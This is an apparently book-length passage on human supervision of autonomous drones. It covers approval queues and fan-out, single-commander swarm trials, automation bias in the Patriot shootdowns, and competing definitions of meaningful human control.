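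To see how much waiting matters, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them serving officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when they were in a queue and 264 seconds when nobody had noticed their trouble. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only when the operator was not busy with anything else, so these longer waits happened while the operator was idle and a drone circled for no reason or flew into a danger zone.

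These delays cut the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. The loss was 36 per cent with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods in the schedule and suggested changes, and its users became so absorbed in adjusting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is rough. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so the times measured in it don't apply directly to a real control room.

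*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) finds that the old formulas are still too optimistic because their variables mix up what a robot can do with how a person behaves.

### Approvals as a queue

An approval gate gives the operator another reason to attend to a drone, because every proposal needs an answer. The added workload is easy to underestimate. Suppose the software makes an average of one proposal a minute for each drone, and the operator takes an average of 12 seconds to look at the map and decide. Four drones then require 48 seconds of decisions every minute, so the operator is busy 80 per cent of the time and seems to have 12 seconds a minute to spare.

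The spare seconds don't prevent a queue, because proposals don't arrive evenly. Three may come at once, followed by a minute of nothing, and the operator can't use the quiet minute to answer proposals that haven't arrived yet. Engineers have a standard formula for a queue like this. It assumes that proposals arrive at random and that decision times follow an exponential distribution, with many quick decisions and a few long ones:

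average wait = decision time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

For four drones, this gives a wait of 12 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 48 seconds before the operator begins to consider a proposal. The table shows the results for smaller and larger fleets. Its last column is the distance a drone patrolling at 15 metres a second covers between the proposal and the decision.

| Drones | Operator's busy time | Average wait | Wait plus decision | Distance flown |
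|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3 s | 15 s | 225 m |
| 2 | 40% | 8 s | 20 s | 300 m |
| 3 | 60% | 18 s | 30 s | 450 m |
| 4 | 80% | 48 s | 60 s | 900 m |
| 5 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | No stable figure |

Going from three drones to four adds a third to the work and more than doubles the average wait. Some waits are much longer than the average. With four drones, about one proposal in nine waits more than two minutes, and by then the boat at the berth may have left.

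The simple fan-out formula allows five drones here, since each drone runs alone for 48 seconds and then needs 12 seconds of attention, and 48 / 12 + 1 = 5. But the formula gives the fleet size at which the operator has no spare time and the queue becomes unmanageable, so a sensible fleet is smaller. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, the port should use at most three drones.

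The result depends on the assumptions. If every decision took exactly 12 seconds, the average wait with four drones would halve to 24 seconds. Whether new proposals keep coming while old ones wait matters even more. Suppose the software made no new proposal for a drone until the operator had answered the last one, and then took another minute on average. Five drones would then wait only about 12 seconds each, but together they would produce 3.6 proposals a minute instead of five. Boats would keep turning up at the same rate, so the queue would be shorter partly because the software would not propose looking at some of them.

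### Shortening the queue

The easiest way to shorten the queue is to decide faster. If the operator takes 6 seconds to decide instead of 12, the average wait with four drones falls from 48 seconds to 4. Tired operators will discover this on their own. The formula gives the same wait whether operators are faster because they read the map more quickly or because they have stopped reading it, so a port that judges them by waiting time will reward both.

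The port could do better by making each approval cover more. If the operator approved a whole task for each drone every four minutes, and took 20 seconds over each approval, eight drones would keep them busy two-thirds of the time and proposals would wait 40 seconds on average. The fleet would be twice as large and the queue slightly shorter, but the operator would have less control over what happens within each task.

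The port could also cut the number of proposals. If a standing grant covered half the trips, the operator of four drones would get two proposals a minute, and the wait would drop to 8 seconds.

Or it could hire a second operator. If each took two drones, proposals would again wait 8 seconds. If both answered proposals from all four drones, the wait would be about 2 seconds, because neither would sit idle while the other had a queue. But sharing would also require both people to follow the whole fleet and to know what the other has just approved, which the calculation leaves out.

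None of this makes the original arrangement practical for a large fleet. If each drone makes one proposal a minute and each decision takes 12 seconds, 100 drones would need 20 people working without pause, or 29 people who were busy 70 per cent of the time.

### One commander and more than 100 vehicles

Yet one person has commanded more than 100 vehicles. DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) spent four years developing fleets of up to 250 small aircraft and ground robots to help infantry in cities. Two contractor teams tested their systems in mock towns that the U.S. Army uses for training. In the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, the team led by Raytheon BBN put one commander in charge of up to 226 vehicles, some real and some simulated, according to *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023).

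The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table, with the vehicles moving through it. Most orders were "tactics", such as watching a building. The commander could click on the building and then on the tactic, and a program called the dispatcher would choose five drones, one for the roof and four for the walls. The vehicles planned their own routes. A mission plan written in advance grouped many tactics into phases, and each phase started when the commander gave a signal.

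Commanders could be more specific by ordering a tactic for a labelled group or for particular vehicles, or even by placing individual waypoints. More specific orders took more human effort, so the interface steered commanders towards leaving the choice to the dispatcher.

Another OFFSET interface let the operator draw on a map. *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023) describes how software recognised a sketched symbol as a tactic and replaced it with an icon, which the operator could move, erase or open to set details such as the height and the number of robots. The tactic did not start until the operator pressed "Execute Now". This approval gate kept a person in the loop for every tactic. The robots then bid for the work, meaning that the network compared how well they suited each part. Unless the operator had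 already circled the robots they wanted, they therefore approved the tactic before the software had settled which robots would go.

Julie Adams, who led the study of the commanders' workload, compared their job to a quarterback's, which is to pick a play and make small adjustments. She told Oregon State University that one person can't drive every vehicle in so large a fleet.

The commander also had help from people who laid out the vehicles, changed batteries, watched for accidents and revived robots that the exercise had put out of action, and from a team leader who passed on instructions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a report on another OFFSET system, lists five human roles, including a swarm operator and a "swarm health engineer". In that team, the commander set the objectives and the plan but did not directly command the swarm.

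### How hard the commanders worked

The workload study, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), opens by answering "Yes!" During 12 shifts of the final exercise, sensors recorded two commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm used these measurements to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or about 3 per cent, reached that threshold.

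The figure is encouraging but supports a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on it since 2017. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated the visual part of the workload using an average from a model of someone supervising one aircraft. That is a large part of the workload to estimate for someone watching 100 vehicles in a headset. However, stress probably raised some of the scores, because it increases heart rate even in someone who is hardly moving. The study measured the commanders' workload but not how many of their orders were wrong.

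The 3 per cent is also an average across shifts that ranged from fewer than 35 available vehicles to well over 100. The largest fleets did not produce the most overload, which suggests that fleet size was not its main cause. The highest share of estimates showing overload in any shift was 9.5 per cent (72 of 761), on a rainy day when the team worked in a hotel conference room with 26 simulated vehicles.

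On 16 November, when important visitors came to watch, the plan was to send out all 91 physical vehicles at once, but only 74 deployed in the first 35 minutes. Drones blocked one another over the launch area. The commander would normally have left the drones to sort this out, but with the visitors watching, the commander began giving extra orders within minutes. In the 35 minutes before the visitors left, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload.

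The next day the mobile network kept failing. The longest continuous overload of the exercise lasted four and a quarter minutes, while the commander was trying to get orders through to 30 simulated vehicles. About half an hour later, with the simulation working, the same commander had more than 100 vehicles carrying out tasks, and their workload mostly stayed in the normal range.

The commanders' accounts fit this pattern. One felt "red lined" when the dispatcher could not safely choose the vehicles. In an early shift that mixed real and simulated drones, the dispatcher might have launched real ones while the safety crew stood nearby, so the commander had to select the simulated ones by hand. At another point, vehicle reports arrived at least half a minute late, and the team kept giving orders without knowing where anything was. "We were flying blind," the commander said. Both commanders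 found it tiring to select vehicles one at a time, and one called it error-prone. They also mentioned the effort of talking to colleagues outside the headset.

The final shift had a second commander. The two divided the town between them and talked to coordinate whenever they worked near the boundary. One reported a lower workload than usual, but the other reported a higher one because of the extra talk and having to work out which of them had caused something near the middle. According to Walker and colleagues, the software had no way to reserve vehicles for one commander, so a drone that one of them was counting on could become unavailable a moment later. Two operators sharing the port's queue would have the same problem.

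Real buildings and people would be harder to deal with than the exercise, in which printed codes that cameras can read easily stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs. Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable recognition could add to the commander's work. Live video might not help, because the team found in earlier exercises that poor pictures and limited radio capacity made it of little use outdoors. At the port, the decision to approve a closer look at a boat would often depend on that kind of picture.

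### When the fleet grows or shrinks during a shift

Drones leave to recharge, break down or join from elsewhere, so the number an operator controls rarely stays the same throughout a shift. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two online studies of how such changes affect operators. In these studies, 34 people watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

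The first study used 4 to 20 drones, and the number either stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. Whether the number had just gone up or down had little effect on accuracy, but it did affect how demanding people found the task. Compared with when the number had not changed, they generally rated the same number of drones as equally or less demanding after an increase, and equally or more demanding after a decrease, as if some of the strain of the larger group remained.

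The second study used 8 to 24 drones and changed the number by up to 16 at a time. Jumps of four produced ratings similar to those in the first study. With jumps of eight or more, the effect on the ratings faded, but accuracy got worse after increases and better after decreases. Hunt and colleagues had predicted that larger jumps would move the ratings further from the baseline. They attribute the smaller effect to a mental "reset", which may be right, but they proposed this after the fact and didn't test it separately.

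For the port, the drop in accuracy matters more. People who suddenly had eight more drones to watch were less accurate than people already watching the larger number, and their workload ratings did not reveal the difference. If drones have to join in the middle of a shift, it would be safer to add two at a time. This advice is tentative because the participants gave no orders, the clips lasted only seven seconds, and a real system could usually detect a missing drone by itself. Hunt and colleagues also argue that no single limit applies generally, because the number of drones a person can handle changes with the task, the interface and the behaviour of the swarm.

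### Why both answers are true

One person commanded more than 100 vehicles in OFFSET, but according to the queue calculation, one person can approve the movements of only three or four. These figures are compatible because they count different units of command.

Walker and colleagues report 147 tactics per shift in the final exercise, where shifts lasted between one and three and a half hours. The port's operator, with four drones each making one proposal a minute, would have to make 240 decisions an hour, which is more than the number of orders the commander of the much larger fleet gave in a whole shift.

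The next table compares three units of command for the same 100 drones: a waypoint every ten seconds, a proposed movement every minute, or one order every ten minutes to each group of five. These intervals are assumed, as is a time of 12 seconds for every decision.

| What the person approves | Decisions per hour | People needed if they never pause |
|---|---|---|
| Each drone's next waypoint | 36,000 | 120 |
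| Each drone's next movement | 6,000 | 20 |
| A task for each group of five | 120 | 0.4 |

A group order probably takes longer than 12 seconds to consider. Even if each one took a full minute, two people would have just enough time for them.

Walker and colleagues describe the same difference by how the demand for attention grows with the fleet. If a person steers each robot separately, twice as many robots need twice as much attention. If the person also has to coordinate the robots with one another, the demand grows faster than the fleet. If the robots coordinate themselves and the person commands them as one group, the demand may hardly grow. Pendleton, in *Human-Swarm Interaction*, found that workload stayed stable as a swarm grew, although it varied with how the person interacted with the swarm. The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) also reports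 that workload can stay constant if people use controls designed for the group.

According to Walker and colleagues, fan-out no longer applies in that last case because the operator has only one thing to attend to. A swarm may even do better if the operator leaves it alone for a while, an effect researchers call "neglect benevolence". After an order, the swarm's members need time to settle into a new pattern, and another order that comes too soon makes them start again.

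An operator can't always control a fleet as a group, however. In OFFSET, commanders gave orders to large groups of vehicles early in a mission. Later, as communication and automation failures mounted and the remaining targets called for precise positioning, they often went back to tasking vehicles individually, sometimes one waypoint at a time. Each of those vehicles then needed as much attention as it would in a small fleet, but the fleet was too large to control that way. A port that sized its drone fleet for group orders would need a second person on call for these situations, or a way to bring most of the drones home while the operator handled the rest one by one.

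## Do operators notice when the machine is wrong?

In the queue calculations, a proposal counts as dealt with once the operator has answered it, even if the answer is wrong. With four drones each making one proposal a minute, the port's operator answers 240 an hour. If one in 200 is wrong, a wrong proposal comes up about every 50 minutes and looks just like the correct ones. An operator who approves everything will catch none of these mistakes and still be right 99.5 per cent of the time.

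Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a person checks a machine. A better measure is what people do when the machine is wrong. To observe this in a short experiment, researchers usually have to make the machine wrong far more often than any port would accept, which may make people more suspicious than they would be at work.

### Four ways to miss an error

An operator can miss a mistake for several reasons. The table applies four of them to the dinghy at berth 4.

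| Failure | What goes wrong | At the port |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The operator accepts the machine's advice instead of checking for themselves | The read-back names the launch at berth 6, and the operator approves it with the dinghy in plain view on drone 2's video |
| Complacency | The operator checks less because the machine has been right so far | After 300 good routes, the operator no longer looks at the map before approving |
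| Loss of vigilance | Attention fades with time on the task | At three in the morning, the operator looks straight at the video and doesn't notice the dinghy |
| Loss of situation awareness | The operator doesn't know enough about what is going on to judge | The operator is awake and suspicious, but has lost track of why drone 3 left the fence |

The first two overlap, since both involve relying too much on the machine, but the distinctions still help in choosing a remedy. For example, a break may help a tired operator, but it won't help a well-rested one who has stopped checking.

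*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to: errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no alert appeared. If the port's software never lists the dinghy and the operator never looks for it, that is an error of omission. Better software can make both kinds more likely. The paper cites a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

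People can also trust a machine too little. Researchers call this disuse or algorithm aversion, and false alarms often cause it, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). If a port lowered its alert threshold after a missed dinghy, the extra false alarms could lead the operator to dismiss every alert.

### Two aircraft shot down by their own side

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot air defence system's software classifies whatever its radar tracks. The Patriot crew's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them.

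The crew checked the aircraft by sending it an electronic query known as IFF, for "identification friend or foe", and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery couldn't try a second, unencrypted form of IFF because it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and its crew had a limited picture of the surrounding airspace.

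The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007) gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. Neither account explains the difference, and the two figures may cover different parts of the event. The British inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

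In training, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised recognising typical threats more than spotting false alarms. Hawley quotes the U.S. Army's inquiry, which criticised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training never covered this. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

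Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). The batteries reported a missile to the command centre, which had to act quickly and ordered one battery to launch status. The published summary of the investigation doesn't explain why the batteries misidentified the jet, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

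The symbol on the screen deserved less trust than the crews gave it, because real missiles were rare. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles, according to a SpaceNews report on a review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would show about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the missile symbols would be wrong. In fact, U.S. crews fired at nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. One of those aircraft, the Tornado, was the only target they engaged as an anti-radiation missile during the war.

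MIT Technology Review reported that the board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and recommended giving operators more control. Hawley's account of a later test suggests that this is not enough. The Army tried out new software and a new command post meant to give crews a better picture, but mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". Training had gone badly, so the result doesn't show that the new design was a mistake, but it does show that crews with better equipment can still make the old errors.

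### Does waiting for consent catch more mistakes?

Management by consent should give an operator a better chance of catching a bad proposal than management by exception, because the software can't act until the operator responds. In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, consent and exception for people supervising up to four simulated drones. Consent produced the best performance and situation awareness. But Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a later study led by Ruff found no difference.

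This paper analyses errors from the experiment with 12 people and four drones that also produced the waiting times in the fan-out formula. Occasionally, a chat message cancelled a target, and the operator had to make sure that no drone attacked it. In the version that worked by exception, the software fired unless the operator pressed a button to veto the shot, and some operators let it fire at targets that a message had cancelled.

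Users of one of the four interface versions destroyed more cancelled targets than users of two of the others, even though they scored highest on questions about what was currently happening. Cummings and Mitchell see this as complacency and possibly automation bias. These operators knew what the drones were doing but evidently didn't compare it with their latest orders. However, users of the most basic version, which showed the schedule as a plain text table, also made more errors than the same two groups. With so few people using each version, the differences were not statistically significant.

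These studies don't settle whether operators catch more mistakes under consent than under exception. The better argument for consent at the port is still that drone 3 stays on patrol if nobody answers.

### What two hours of approvals do to attention

Even an approval gate that works well at the start of a shift may work less well later. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had 131 students supervise four simulated drones for two hours. In the harder of two main tasks, software marked the tanks in a picture that it classified as enemies and recommended whether to authorise a strike. Friendly and enemy tanks differed slightly in size and barrel length. The student had 20 seconds to confirm or change the recommendation. The software was right 60 per cent of the time for about half of the students and 86.7 per cent for the rest.

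With the less reliable software, accuracy held steady for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes, when students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. Accuracy dipped less with the more reliable software. After 45 minutes, students also let more pictures time out without opening them. The job was undemanding, with about two tasks a minute in total, and students rated their workload at 32 to 40 out of 100.

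Students agreed with the software less and less during the tank task, although Wohleber et al. had expected them to rely on it more as they tired. At first they agreed more often than its accuracy justified, and by the end less often. Wohleber et al. suggest that judging the software's advice had become an extra task, which students dropped to save effort. If so, a port can't treat a rising number of refusals late in the shift as evidence of careful review.

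The students were not trained operators, and people in real control rooms can often take short breaks. There is also some evidence that having more to do helps people stay alert. Wohleber et al. cite a 2007 experiment in which attention didn't fade when people could click the mouse to destroy the threats they detected. The port's operator might stay alert longer if they sometimes planned a route or flew a drone themselves.

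### A warning through the skin

An operator who only monitors can lose track of the overall situation even without being tired or too trusting. One response is to warn them through a sense other than sight. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested a vest with 40 small vibrating motors. Eighteen people monitored a simulated self-driving car, with other cars in eight positions around it, and a simulated drone, with other drones in 14 positions at three heights. In each trial, up to three of these surrounding vehicles closed in at 15 metres a second. Participants then reported how many had approached, from where and in what order.

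They did this with screens alone, with the vest alone and with both. The vest vibrated on the side the danger came from and, for the drone, also indicated whether the danger was above or below. The table shows how participants rated their own situation awareness, with higher scores meaning better awareness.

| Vehicle | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
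| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

The vest raised the ratings without increasing the reported workload, which is promising for an operator already watching four videos. Watching the drone was harder than watching the car, whichever type of display was used.

But the scores measure how aware people felt. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which ratings of this type tracked people's confidence, while questions asked during pauses in the task measured what they knew. Wang and colleagues don't report how often participants located the hazards correctly. A tone also announced the danger about ten seconds into every trial, so participants never had to stay alert through a long period in which nothing happened.

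The experiment included no wrong or missing alerts either. At the port, a vest could alert the operator to a crane across drone 3's route, but it would vibrate only for boats that the recognition model had detected. It would not vibrate for the undetected dinghy, and an operator who had come to rely on the vest might be less likely to look.

### Explanations and confidence scores

A natural remedy is to show operators why the software proposes something. Mercado and colleagues tested this in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles, and a software agent offered a first- and second-choice plan for each mission. The agent was wrong in three of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent, so someone who always accepted its advice would have been right in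 five.

The researchers varied how much of the agent's reasoning appeared on the screen. People performed better when they saw more of it, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. Earlier studies had found that showing the reasoning slowed people down. This study is the best evidence for showing an operator the reasons behind a proposal. But its agent was wrong more than a third of the time, so it doesn't show whether people would keep reading the reasons if the agent were wrong once in 200 proposals.

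Trust also rose as the agent revealed more. This is useful if people trust good plans more and bad plans less, but an explanation can also make a bad plan more convincing. *Trusting the Tool* summarises some research in which explanations increased over-reliance and other research in which they reduced it because checking the answer was easier than solving the problem alone. At the port, an operator can easily check "small boat, 20 metres from the tanker" when it appears beside a picture. "Unusual movement pattern" is harder to check, and an operator might accept it because it sounds like a reason.

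A confidence score is quicker to read. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the software highlighted upcoming busy periods without giving one. Busy periods in the next five minutes were highly likely, but those 10 to 15 minutes away were much less certain. Under pressure, operators treated them all as equally likely.

Studies have found both benefits and drawbacks to displaying uncertainty. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), people seemed to find the interface harder to use when it showed uncertainty, but they performed better and relied more on its key parts. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), showing more of the agent's reasoning raised trust up to a point, but adding uncertainty didn't raise it further. That may be good, since the purpose of showing uncertainty is to keep people from trusting the agent too much.

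### Slowing the decision down

The port could block the "approve" button for a few seconds so the operator has to look at the map. It is unclear whether this would help. Earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure worsens automation bias, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI.

In the Tornado case, a delay would probably have helped because the radar would have picked up new information. A delay at the port could also help if drone 2's camera moved closer to the boat while the operator waited. If no new information arrives, the operator may just wait for the button to light up.

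When the operator is already busy, taking slightly longer over each decision can make waits much longer. With four drones, lengthening each decision from 12 seconds to 14 would raise the average wait from 48 seconds to more than three minutes, according to the queue formula used earlier. Delay can also be dangerous for the operators themselves. If the symbol on a Patriot crew's screen is a missile, waiting may kill the crew.

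A better use of the extra time is to have people decide before they see the machine's advice. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. The operator at the port could mark any boats in the video that deserved a visit before seeing which ones the software had marked. Any difference would give the operator a specific reason to look again. This takes too long for 240 proposals an hour, but it would be practical for flights over the passenger terminal.

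### Planted errors and shorter stints

The port could test whether operators check proposals by slipping deliberate mistakes into the queue, such as a proposal to inspect an empty berth. The software would have to block these flights even if the operator approved them. One planted error an hour would give eight results in an eight-hour night, too few to judge one person's shift. A month would give about 240, enough to compare two versions of the screen.

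Planted errors may also keep people alert by making mistakes less rare. The Defense Science Board recommended something similar when it proposed that Patriot crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". That recommendation is not a test result, and it concerns training rather than live work. In a live queue, each planted error takes up the operator's time. If the fakes are easy to recognise, operators will learn to spot them and may still miss real mistakes. They could also dismiss a strange but genuine proposal as another test.

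The port could also replace the operator before attention fades. Wohleber et al.'s results suggest changing over after about 45 minutes, although they didn't test rotation. Their students recovered when the end was in sight, so short stints with a clear finish might also help for that reason. But 45-minute stints would mean ten handovers in an eight-hour night, and each time the new operator wouldn't yet know what the drones were doing. Overlapping the stints by a few minutes would reduce this problem, but the port would have to pay two people for that time.

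### A second reviewer

Two reviewers can catch far more wrong proposals than one if they make different mistakes. If each misses one wrong proposal in five and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in 25. But if both are looking at the same faulty map, they may miss all the same ones, and then the second reviewer slows the process without catching any more errors.

In the F/A-18 case, the command centre received matching reports from two batteries, which must have looked like confirmation, but both reports were wrong. So a second reviewer at the port would be more useful with a different source of information than the first, such as a quayside camera or the harbour master's list of expected boats.

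### When people do catch mistakes

Human review often works better than the Patriot cases suggest. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators destroyed seven cancelled targets in the sessions with many changes of plan and one in the calmer sessions. Each person nominally had two chances to make this mistake in the calmer sessions instead of three, but that explains only a small part of the difference. When they had enough time, operators almost always avoided the cancelled targets, whichever version of the software they used.

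Operators also seem more likely to notice errors when they have experience and a stake in the result. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others, all of which used experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the studies that found bias paid online workers to judge things they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly, so the studies may exaggerate how often a professional would accept bad advice.

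Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may be the reason, but say they can't prove it. Answering before seeing the advice also reduces over-reliance, but a Patriot crew sees the machine's classification first.

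Time and expertise are of little use without something to check the machine against. The port's operator could catch the wrong berth in the read-back because they had seen the dinghy on drone 2's video, which was independent of the software's list. The people who fired on the Tornado had the machine's symbol and an unanswered radio query to go on. The British inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

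Operators also need to be able to refuse a suggestion without extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If the port lets the operator approve with one click but requires a written reason for every refusal, it will get more approvals, including wrong ones.

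Operators can also cause deaths by overruling a machine that is right. In 1988 the U.S. warship *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own.

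## When is human control meaningful?

The Patriot crews and the crew of the *Vincennes* were in the loop, but few people would call those shootdowns examples of good human control. "Meaningful human control" is the usual term for what a person needs beyond being one of the causes of an action. Campaigners, philosophers and engineers have proposed definitions that differ on whether a person must approve every action.

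### What the phrase was meant to exclude

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal limits on weapons. The British government had promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper described an unmanned aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. It said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal.

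Article 36 objected that the promise excluded almost nothing. Somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a minister could describe practically any weapon as under human control. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude weapons whose only human input is their settings. It was also meant to exclude cases where a person presses a button because a computer prompts them to, as Article 36 (2015) explained in a later briefing.

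The 2013 paper listed three requirements for meaningful control. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. These requirements apply to each attack. One attack may include several objects, but control is no longer meaningful if the weapon goes on to make further attacks that each need fresh deliberation.

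Others soon dropped the words "individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that this left unclear whether humans should control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defines fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Anyone who wants to ban weapons on that definition must first settle what the phrase means.

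### Two operators at the port

The port's drones carry no weapons, but two ways of running them show where the accounts differ.

One operator, the clicker, approves every small movement the software proposes. A proposal comes every five seconds, so the clicker approves 720 an hour and 5,760 in an eight-hour night.

The other operator, the watcher, sets limits before the shift. A drone may leave the fence only to look at a boat within 50 metres of a tanker. Only one drone may be outside the fence at a time, for at most five minutes. It must fly no lower than 60 metres and stay clear of the airspace over the passenger terminal. The permission ends at six in the morning. During the shift, the watcher gives no further approvals but follows the drones on the map and can order any of them to hold.

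Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe a person, much like the clicker, who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. A human fires the weapon, but knows nothing about the target or the consequences. Horowitz and Scharre therefore require that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, that they have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, and that designers have tested the weapon and trained its operators, so that control is effective.

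Horowitz and Scharre arrived at this list by looking at how armed forces already use weapons, and they reject any definition that would outlaw weapons people have long accepted. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another campaign group, had called for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of aborting an attack quickly. People who used catapults had neither. Horowitz and Scharre also note that at least 30 countries have defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each target. People control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch them on, and watching them so they can switch them off. The watcher at the port works in much the same way.

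This method assumes that control over existing weapons is good enough. The Patriot, which belongs to this family of defences, gives some reason to doubt that.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapt Fischer and Ravizza's theory from the philosophy of free will. It holds that a person is responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces, for example, may see good reason to go outside and help an injured neighbour but still stay indoors. Their behaviour comes from their own mind but doesn't respond to the reasons they recognise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to decisions that pass through machines and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

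The first, "tracking", requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons. One can test this by asking whether drone 3 would stay on patrol if there were a good reason to keep it there, and whether it would leave if that reason disappeared.

A good record doesn't prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well on new pictures only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. Likewise, all 5,760 movements on the clicker's night may have been harmless only because the proposals were harmless. The clicker would have approved them even if a rescue helicopter had been landing at the terminal.

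The drone might still have stayed away if the harbour master had closed the airspace over the terminal and the software had enforced the closure. A system can track the reasons of designers, lawmakers or anyone else with a legitimate say, not only those of its operator. Tracking can therefore succeed even when the operator clicks without thinking, but the clicks contribute nothing to it.

"Tracing" requires at least one designer or user of the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person needn't be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver can't drive safely, but if they crash, we trace the crash back to their decision to drink before driving.

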